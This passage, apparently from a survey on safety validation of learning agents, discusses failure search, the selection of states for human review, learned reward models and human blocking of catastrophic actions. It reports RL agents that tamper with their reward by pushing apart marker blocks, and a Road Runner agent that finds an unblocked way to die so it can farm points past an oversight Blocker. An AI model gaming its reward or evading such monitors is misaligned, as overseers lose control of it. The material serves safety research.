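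Later methods get more out of the same log. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaced the random batches with a search that keeps changing a configuration to raise its predicted risk. It found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. (*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds variety among the configurations as a second goal.)

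Xu and colleagues point out that such counts can include old failures, because the search often starts from failures in the log and may return them, so they count only new configurations. Their predictor learns to predict the whole run step by step, including the agent's actions, and estimates the risk from how the predicted runs end. With this predictor, an average of 12.2 of the 50 configurations proposed for DonkeyCar were new failures, compared with 6.8 for the best earlier predictor. For parking, the figures were 14.5 and 11.2.

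An adversary that chooses disturbances throughout a run can also reuse what it learned from earlier versions of the system it is testing. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) let a new adversary combine the networks of previous ones, learning which to rely on in each state. They tested this on ten successive versions of an agent in a small grid world, and on a driving program whose blind spot shrank from 30° to 6°. It cut training by up to half for some of the grid-world versions and more than tenfold for some of the driving versions. But in a second set of grid worlds, whose agents were equally competent but failed in different ways, the method was slower than starting from scratch. Adding a layer that learned to translate between one system's states and another's made it faster again, by up to half.

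### From a cheap simulator to a faithful one

A simplified simulator can play the same role as a weaker agent. It runs much faster than a faithful one, but some of its failures are *spurious*, meaning that they result from the simplification and would not happen in the faithful simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator and then adapt each failure with the *backward algorithm*. This is the kind of training that refined failures in the Go-Explore study, adapted here to two simulators:

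1. Replay the disturbances from the cheap failure in the faithful simulator to get a trajectory. It need not end in failure.
2. Train an adversary on runs that start ten steps before the end of that trajectory.
3. Whenever a batch of runs contains a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier.
4. If training from a starting point reaches its time limit without a failure, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the candidate as spurious.

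The first runs are short, so the algorithm can reject many spurious failures without much simulation. The adversary can also change the original disturbances to find a similar failure nearby if the exact one doesn't carry over.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a simple driving program approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They simplified the simulator in four ways and counted the steps needed to find a collision.

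| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Faithful steps, backward algorithm | Same, keeping the cheap adversary's network | Faithful steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter to track the pedestrian | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
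| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

In the first three cases, the method takes more steps across both simulators than the direct search does, so it saves time only if low-fidelity steps are much faster than high-fidelity ones, as they often are. In a fifth test, Koren and colleagues transferred a failure to DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by Nvidia. This took 4,060 steps and ten hours, or about nine seconds a step. Reusing the adversary's network from the low-fidelity simulator was faster in every case the table reports, but in other trials it found no failure where a new network did. All five candidates led to failures in the high-fidelity simulator, so these tests don't show how reliably the algorithm rejects spurious ones.

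The collisions the method found in the four comparisons were also more likely than those from the direct search. But the faithful simulator may have failures with no close counterpart in the less faithful one, and the method directs the search away from them. Koren and colleagues therefore warn against using it to estimate the total failure probability.

### Testing two systems together

The backward algorithm finishes with the low-fidelity simulator before switching to the high-fidelity one. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an expensive system, the *target*, and a cheaper one, the *proxy*, throughout the search and keeps checking how well they agree. The target may be a real robot, and the proxy may be a simulator or a related controller.

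A network trained on the target tests so far predicts how badly the target will do in a scenario s. The method corrects this prediction with proxy results from similar scenarios:

μ(s) = average of (r − βy) over n scenarios + β · average of y over k others,

where r is the predicted severity on the target and y is the severity on the proxy. The two β terms cancel on average. If r and y rise and fall together, subtracting βy removes some of the noise. With the best β, the variance falls by the fraction ρ²·k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between r and y. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes at most a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 removes about 2%. The correction cannot remove any bias in the network's own predictions.

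To choose the next tests, the method first picks scenarios that are far from those already tested or that lie between clusters of them. It keeps the ones whose corrected prediction counts as a failure, sorts these into groups, and tests one from the middle of each group. Parashar and colleagues measure coverage of scenario space by how far apart the failures are.

In one of their four tasks, a real four-legged robot had to follow velocity commands, and a simulation served as the proxy. Each method had 30 tests on the robot. Their method found failures in about 60% of its tests, compared with 50% for an earlier method that also uses a proxy. About 20% of its tests were severe failures, while the earlier method found none. Each of these figures averages only two repetitions. On driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, their method found failures in about 32% of 170 tests, compared with 21–23%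 for random choice. Finding failures this common is a very different problem from finding failures that occur once in a million tests.

The fourth task was recognizing vehicles in real traffic images, with a synthetic copy of the images as the proxy. Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | Tests that found a failure | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|
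| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the proxy | 17% | 0.72 |
| Without the preference for new scenarios | 30% | 0.60 |
| Without that preference or the grouping | 32% | 0.48 |
| Preference for new scenarios only | 11% | 0.91 |

Without the preference for new scenarios, the method finds more failures, but they are closer together, so a reviewer would probably see more repetition. How much the proxy helps depends on the correlation, as the formula implies. The correlation was about 0.5 for these images, and the proxy helped. For nuPlan it was about 0.15 in the regions where failures occur, and the method found slightly more failures without the proxy (35% of tests, compared with 32% with it).

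### Mapping the boundary of failure

If a scenario has only two or three inputs, a tester may be able to map the entire region in which the system fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from nearby tests and also gives its own uncertainty. It needs only a yes/no result from each test. In every round the method picks three new points:

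- one where the model is most uncertain, to look for undiscovered failure regions;
- one on the predicted boundary between failure and safety, to locate it more precisely;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to p, so that most effort goes to the likely failures.

The first two choices also favour likely inputs at the start, but this preference fades so that the search eventually reaches unlikely ones. If the system always gives the same result for the same input, the tester then evaluates the fitted model on a grid of 500 × 500 points. The tester estimates P as the share of the probability under p that lies in the predicted failure region.

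Moss and colleagues tried it on three artificial problems, each with two inputs, that had one, two and three failure regions. After 999 tests, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. They also fitted the same model to tests spread evenly or at random, and the best of these alternatives had errors of 26%, 17% and 0.3%. On the first problem, plain Monte Carlo found no failures in 252,500 runs.

All three kinds of point contribute. With 90 tests on the problem with two failure regions, choosing only boundary points gave an error of 94%, because the search concentrated on one of them. Choosing only uncertain points gave an error of 4.4%, and combining all three kinds gave 3.6%. On a simulated agent that fails at random at a rate of about 1 in 2,400, about 9% of the method's tests ended in failure. For random systems like this, the estimate uses importance weights on the actual tests instead of the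 grid.

The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Each test set the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the image. A test failed if the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, and the failures fell in several separate regions of angle and distance. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests. At that probability, plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures in 999 tests. The true probability is unknown, and Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances.

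They suggest adding inputs such as roll angle, weather and time of day, but this would be difficult. With six inputs, a thousand tests would be much further apart, and the model could easily miss a small failure region between them. Running more tests would narrow the gaps, but the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. A six-input grid as fine as theirs would also have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, so the probability estimate would need a different method.

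## Choosing which states a reviewer sees

Splitting the walk with 2,060 runs per stage produces about 1,000 runs that reach 20. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 85 hours to judge them all, and would see much the same failure every time. In half a day, the reviewer could judge a few dozen. The tester therefore has to choose which failing trajectories to show. A trajectory may last for thousands of time steps, so the tester also has to choose which moment of it to show.

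### The moment to show

Every run of the walk that ends in catastrophe passes 10, 14 and 17 before reaching 20, so a warning at any of these positions would precede every catastrophe. The positions differ in how many warnings are false and how much time they leave before the catastrophe.

| Warn at | State risk | Runs that get there | Warnings per catastrophe | Average moves left in runs that fail |
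|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,023 | 1,025 | 30 |
| 14 | 1.6% | 1 in 16,383 | 64 | 18 |
| 17 | 12.5% | 1 in 131,071 | 8 | 9 |

Ten million runs contain about ten catastrophes. With the threshold at 10, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each warning from those runs would need about 815 hours. Raising the threshold to 14 reduces this to about 51 hours, and raising it to 17 reduces it to about six.

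If the overseer could stop a run instantly, the best threshold would be 19, where only half of the warnings are false. An earlier warning is worth its false alarms only because people and machines take time to react. Suppose that stopping a run takes five moves. About half of the failing runs that reach 17 get to 20 within five moves, so the warning comes too late for them. From 14, no run can reach 20 in fewer than six. A threshold of 14 is therefore always in time, at the price of eight times as many warnings. (The stuck sensor gives no warning at any of these thresholds, because its marker jumps straight from 1 to 20.)

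Many systems also have states from which no action can prevent a catastrophe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a stopped lorry and has no room to swerve, it will crash whatever it does. This state is still useful for diagnosis, since it may show that the car's software had lost track of the lorry. But a warning at this point is too late to prevent the crash, and training on this state won't prevent crashes either, because there is no right action to learn.

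For prevention, the reviewer needs to see the last state in which the choice of action still mattered. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of its total future reward if it takes action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. On an empty road, all actions lead to similar outcomes and I is small. It is small again once a crash is certain, because all actions are equally bad. In between, it should peak where the agent could still have saved itself. The weakness is that Q comes from the agent. An agent that doesn't recognise a danger will give its fatal decision a low importance, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may miss states that people would consider important.

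A tester can compare the failed run with successful ones instead of relying on the agent's judgement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. It dates the start of a failure to the earlier of two times: when the hand last lost its grip on the object it needed, and when nine in ten successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached.

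### Failures that nobody could have avoided

Some failures would have happened whatever the agent did. Christiano's oracle would not count these as catastrophes, and they waste a reviewer's time. Corso, Du and colleagues dealt with them during the search by rewarding only collisions in which the car had broken driving rules. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead replay each collision. They keep the other vehicle's trajectory fixed and let a reference model control the tested car's speed along its recorded path. If the reference model avoids the collision, they hold the tested car responsible.

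Their main reference is a model of the "careful and competent driver" that UN Regulation 157 sets as the standard for automated lane keeping. After a reaction delay, the model brakes harder when the danger is greater. They repeated the check with a Japanese model of the same standard and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules that Corso, Du and colleagues used. The table compares their collision generator, CARS, with three others on city-driving data.

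| Generator | Attributable under UN model | Under Japanese model | Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21% | 36% | 15% |
| SafeSim | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| CARS | 89% | 80% | 97% |

According to the UN model, a reviewer who watched thirty collisions from STRIVE would see about two that timely braking could have prevented, compared with about 27 in thirty from CARS. Many collisions from the generators other than CARS also involved physically impossible driving. On average, the attacking vehicle exceeded a physical limit on acceleration, jerk or cornering in 36% of time steps in STRIVE and 0.04% in CARS.

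All three models avoided 74% of the CARS collisions and all three failed to avoid 2%. For the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which model is the reference. It would make sense to have a person review some of these collisions instead of relying on one model.

A filter like this can also discard real failures. The reference driver can only brake, so the check treats a collision as unavoidable even if steering would have prevented it. This may partly explain why the attributable share fell to 58% on German roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side. A human standard may also be too lenient for a machine. Koopman argued that the Cruise robotaxi could have avoided its first impact by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, but a reference driver with an ordinary human reaction time would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Xiao and colleagues tested only collisions between vehicles and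 note that pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules.

### Ranking and repetition

The natural way to order the remaining failures is by expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Severity might be the impact speed or an estimate of the injuries. But ranking trajectories one by one can fill the whole list with a single failure mode. Suppose a search has found every failure of a driving system, 1,000 in all, and they fall into three modes:

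| Failure mode | Failures | Probability of each | Probability of the mode | Severity of each | Expected harm of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other car signals a turn but drives straight on | 900 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lorry emerges from fog | 60 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

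The ten most likely failures all involve the pedestrian, a mode with only 14% of the failure probability. When failures are ranked by probability times severity, the top ten all involve lorries. That is a better choice of mode, since lorries account for 69% of the expected harm, but the reviewer still sees only one mode. Under either ranking, the first failure with a misleading turn signal ranks 101st, although this mode has 76% of the failure probability.

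A reviewer can cover all three failure modes in three reviews by seeing one failure from each. The tester should put the mode's total probability and expected harm next to each example, because the reviewer can't tell from a single trajectory how many others resemble it. After importance sampling, the tester can estimate a mode's probability from the weights of its failures.

Ten random draws from the failure distribution would also be better than the ten most likely failures, but about a third of such samples would include no lorry.

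This assumes that someone has sorted the failures into modes. Testers can cluster them by distance, or by principal components (the few combinations of measurements that vary most), but a person then has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common. A cluster can also contain a second failure mode. If a fifth of its members belong to that mode, a single random example will miss it 80% of the time, and five examples will miss it 33% of the time. So it helps to show reviewers several examples from any cluster that accounts for much of the expected harm.

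### Categories with readable rules

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, sort runs into groups that come with a description. They use a decision tree, which sorts runs through a series of yes/no tests. An ordinary tree tests one number at one time, such as whether the climb rate at second 20 was above some value. This works badly when the same event can happen earlier in one run than in another. Their trees instead use tests written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, which has operators such as "at some point" and "at all times". One such test is whether, at some point, the collision-avoidance system's advice was active and the pilot was following it.

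At each branch, a genetic algorithm searches for the question e that minimises

w₁·(impurity) + w₂·(length of e),

where impurity measures how mixed the failures and safe runs are in the two resulting groups, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between accuracy and simplicity. The algorithm splits each group again until it contains only one kind of run or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The answers along the path to a group then form its description, and a table of phrases translates them into English.

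They applied this to 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. The encounters came from stress tests of a prototype collision-avoidance system, and each had 77 measurements per second for 50 seconds. One tree sorted them into 16 categories, six of them for near-collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of the six:

- One aircraft suddenly climbs or descends towards the other in the last few seconds. Pilots take about five seconds to respond, so probably no reasonable system could prevent this.
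- The aircraft cross in altitude and appear to be separating, so the system gives no advice, but then they turn back towards each other.
- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to the first advice, so that following it brings them closer together.

A reviewer can dismiss the first category after one example. The other two involve the system's decisions about when to stay silent and when to revise its advice, and the development team used the results.

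The trees classified about 96% of new encounters correctly, compared with 91% for calling every encounter safe. The reported scores imply that the trees put about 84% of near-collisions in a near-collision category, so a reviewer who looked only at those categories would miss the other 16%. A category may also contain more than one failure mode, because the tree's questions are chosen to separate failures from safe runs rather than one cause from another.

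Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for the description directly, without collecting failures first:

1. Generate 1,000 random descriptions in temporal logic, such as "the other car accelerates hard for the first two time steps".
2. For each description, draw disturbance sequences from p that satisfy it, and simulate them.
3. Score the description by the average of p(x)·1{f(x) ∉ ψ}, which is high if its sequences are likely and lead to failure.
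4. Keep, combine and mutate the best descriptions, and repeat for 30 generations.

In the experiments, the tested car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In one starting situation, the best description was that the oncoming car switches its turn signal at the start. The tested car predicts that it will turn, pulls out, and gets hit, which happened in 99% of the sequences that fit the description. In another situation, the description was a hard acceleration in the first two steps, and 97% of its sequences failed, compared with 0.8% under a simple proposal that made all disturbances equally common. The sequences from the description were also more likely, because it constrains only the disturbances that matter and the rest follow p.

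A sentence like this tells an engineer what to fix, and it generates as many further examples as the reviewer wants. Some of the descriptions are less useful. In the third left-turn situation, only 16% of the matching sequences failed, so the description leaves out something important. In two pedestrian scenarios, all of them failed, but the descriptions fix the pedestrian's acceleration at an exact value throughout the run, which is closer to a single trajectory than to a failure mode. The method also returns only the best description for each starting situation, and Corso and Kochenderfer leave coverage to future work. (*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has language models draft the formulas.)

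### What people learn from selected states

Most experiments that show people selected states are about an agent's general behaviour, not rare catastrophes. They usually test whether viewers can tell a good agent from a worse one.

Amir and Amir summarised Pac-Man agents by taking the five most important states from 50 games and showing each in a clip of 40 time steps. They asked 40 people recruited online to choose which of two agents should play for them, and paid a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The early clips were misleading about the strongest agent because it took more risks at first.

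A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version in which a new clip can replace only the clip most similar to it. For the two agents that were hardest to tell apart, the more varied summaries raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 over the original version, but they made no significant difference for the easier pairs. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, people chose better with important states than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out.

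Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested how people react to such omissions. They call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one. In their first study, they divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states of an agent playing *Pong*, and the sixth learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. Everyone then said whether they trusted the agent and when they would take over. People who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less. Another set lacked an important type of state, which suggested that the agent would miss certain balls. Trust did not fall significantly in that group, and people showed only a weak tendency to take over more often. A reviewer may therefore not notice when a selection leaves out a whole failure mode.

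Their second study compared two driving agents that crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, although the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. For each agent, Huang and colleagues took the most critical tenth of 10,000 states, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Of the 60 participants, those who saw these states said they would take control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one. Those who watched a minute of driving or saw random states showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but most of the differences were not significant.

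A reviewer sometimes needs to see a state that no run has reached. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a network to generate new images of an agent's environment, then searched for images with a chosen property, such as a low expected reward whatever the agent does. In one test, they trained a driving agent among pedestrians who never stepped in front of it. The images it rated as bad showed traffic lights and other cars, but never a person about to be hit. When they then put the agent among distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. ReQueST, a method for learning what people want, also generates states for them to judge.

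In a submarine game, images showing almost no oxygen left appeared for every action, not just for surfacing. This suggested that the agent had not learned that it had to surface, and test games confirmed that it mostly died by suffocation. The researchers drew these conclusions themselves and did not test whether other people would. In the driving example, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing, but in the *Pong* study by Huang and colleagues, a missing type of state had little effect on people's trust.

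Letting reviewers ask for what they want to see may help. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built ASQ-IT, a system that finds clips matching a query, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". They asked 13 graduate students to identify what triggered a driving agent to start trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight students who could make queries identified the trigger exactly, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed list of important clips.

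The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the second group's failure is informative. Four of its five members had suggested the correct trigger earlier, but three of them abandoned it because they could not find clips to test it. They also complained that the clips concentrated on the seconds around a crash and often left out the event that caused the change. A clip chosen for its most dangerous moment should therefore start well before it.

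After a repair, the reviewer has to judge whether the new version is better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent in a small grid world and then decided whether to accept the updated version. Some saw the old and new agents side by side on the board where their scores differed most. Others saw them on a random board or on the board where they had just corrected the agent, and a control group saw no demonstration. Seeing the board with the largest difference helped people most, especially when the update had made the agent worse. People otherwise tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told them that an update could do harm.

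## Human judgement of states the agent has not reached

The reviewers in these experiments judged agents that had finished training. To prevent a catastrophe, a reviewer has to give a judgement before the agent acts in the dangerous state. A person can label imagined trajectories in advance, watch the agent and block its actions as they happen, or answer when the agent asks for help.

### Labelling imagined trajectories

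Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed ReQueST, which teaches an agent what to avoid by asking a person about behaviour that never took place. The person can recognise an unsafe state but may not be able to write a rule for it. The method works as follows:

1. Record trajectories from the environment and train a generative model on them. The model learns which starting states are likely and which state tends to follow each action.
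2. Use the model to synthesize hypothetical trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Ask the person to label every step of them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and convert their average prediction into a reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions. Then deploy an agent that plans ahead with the learned model and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

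In step 2, an optimiser looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be and p is the likelihood under the generative model. J has four versions, and each round produces one query for each:

| J favours trajectories with | Purpose | Query in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement between the networks | Settle uncertain cases | Car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
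| High predicted reward | Catch errors that an agent would exploit | Car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | Car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Large distance from earlier queries | Cover more kinds of behaviour | Car stands still |

In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries did the most harm, because the car seldom left the road unless the search made it do so.

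The second term keeps queries realistic. It resembles the likelihood term in adaptive stress testing, but it covers only how the environment responds, not how the agent behaves. A query in which the agent drives off a cliff is not penalized for that action, as long as the car then falls. With λ = 0, a query about the walk could jump from position 1 to position 20 in one move, while with a very large λ it would have to get there one position at a time.

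The clearest safety result comes from a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner next to the trap during the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines could get human judgements only of states they had reached in training. They learned to recognise no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

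This was an easy test for ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of the environment by hand and set λ to 0, so a query could place the agent anywhere on the map. Labelling random points on the map also worked, but more slowly. The users were simulated by a program that had access to the true rewards and supplied every label. When agents started from the same place in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

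### The test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determines the agent's reward, and touching the blocks is unsafe because it tampers with that reward.

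Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. These 160 person-hours produced 15,000 trajectories for training the simulator. Giving feedback took another 10 person-hours. A contractor watched short clips from the learned simulator and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve had to drop straight to the minimum whenever the agent came too close to an edge or a block.

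Rahtz and colleagues used 700 clips, each showing less than a second of play. The first 500 came from random actions. For the other 200, an optimiser searched for actions with very high or very low predicted reward. Labelling the clips took 10 hours, an average of 51 seconds each, although Rahtz and colleagues give the time per clip as about 90 seconds. At 51 seconds a clip, labelling all the exploration data this way would have taken about 2,800 hours.

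In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes while exploring, so reducing them further would depend on the contractors taking more care. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the unsafe trajectories and repeated the procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before. Apparently the simulator's training data didn't need to include falls, as long as it included the edge of the arena.

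The safer agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average while the standard learner collected all three. In the version with the blocks, however, the standard learner pushed them apart to give itself a permanently high reward, and only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to catastrophes. The learned simulator was not accurate enough to check a finished agent, so Rahtz and colleagues chose some of their settings by running agents in the actual arena, which is impossible if a single failure is unacceptable. The method also relies to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe, and some catastrophes have no such states before them. For example, a porcelain cup held over a stone floor is safe until the robot lets go. Training the simulator on dropped plastic cups might help.

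A learned simulator may also lack the failure. Fifteen thousand runs of the walk would have about a 7% chance of containing even one jump by a stuck sensor. A simulator trained on runs without a jump would have no examples from which to learn one, and a large λ would steer the queries away from jumps.

### Blocking actions as they happen

Watching the real agent avoids the need for a simulator. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent as it learned to play three Atari games. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, the researchers set the Blocker to intervene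 even when the predicted risk was fairly low.

*Trial without Error* used catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In *Pong* the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* the agent must not shoot its own barriers. No catastrophes occurred in either game, and the agents still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

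Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked from causing one, never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the reason seems to be forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops seeing examples of the penalty, and with further training it gradually unlearns the avoidance until it enters the zone again.

Oversight worked less well in the third game, *Road Runner*. A catastrophe there is losing a life on the first level, but an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker failed to block this, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost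 to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. This is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

C = t · ρ · N,

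where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. For *Pong* the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four hours. An agent that already avoided the forbidden zone would have had a ρ of about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to find many rooms before it can fall off all the ledges, they estimate at least a year.

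Searching for failures reduces ρ. Collecting 120 catastrophes from ordinary runs of the walk, at 0.8 seconds a move, would take about 84,000 hours, or 42 working years. If the odds of the walk are swapped, half of the runs fail and ρ falls to about 54, so collecting 120 catastrophes would take less than an hour and a half. Saunders and colleagues recommend looking for catastrophes, possibly in a simulation. However, 120 examples of one failure mode would not train a Blocker to recognise another.

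In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the same work, Evans points out that labelling recorded or simulated runs also lets a person judge tasks that are too fast to supervise live, and step backwards from a failure to find its cause. Live blocking comes too late for a truck that is already speeding on a slippery road. Evans suggests blocking well before an action is dangerous, which leaves room for human error and may give the Blocker an easier rule to learn.

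*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems for real-world robot learning generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its method has a second learning agent decide when to intervene and supply the correction, and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

### Agents that ask for help

Much of what a person sees while supervising an agent is familiar and safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent instead decides when to ask a person for help, and the paper gives conditions under which this provably avoids catastrophe.

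In each of T rounds, the agent observes a state s and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action a has an unknown probability μ(s, a) of avoiding catastrophe in that round, if none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks should approach zero.

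The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖,

where π(s) is the mentor's action in state s and L is a constant. If the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in s′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two states.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose the states are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. There are two actions, and knowing the right one in one section doesn't help in any other. With L = 1, a wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 90% of the sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, it has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor never fails. Plaut and colleagues prove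 more generally that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a general version of the algorithm:

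1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action. It learns from questions that the agent puts to the mentor at random times.
2. The agent looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Let n be the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the random questions limit the number of wrong actions to T^(1/(2n+2)). Each wrong action adds a risk of at most L times the threshold, which is T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a total added risk of at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)). A longer run can have a lower total risk because the agent uses a smaller threshold from the start and asks in more states.

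The bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks at the same rate. The table ignores constants and logarithms here too:

| Dimensions of the state | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1 million | Rounds needed to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The guarantee has no practical use in ten dimensions. The later paper acknowledges that its bounds barely improve on constant asking in high dimensions, and suggests that starting with recorded data could improve them considerably.

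The same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some mistakes are permanent. Many earlier guarantees compared the agent with a good policy only in the states that the agent had reached. An agent that caused a catastrophe with its first action and then acted as well as possible would score well by that measure. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and makes every choice themselves.

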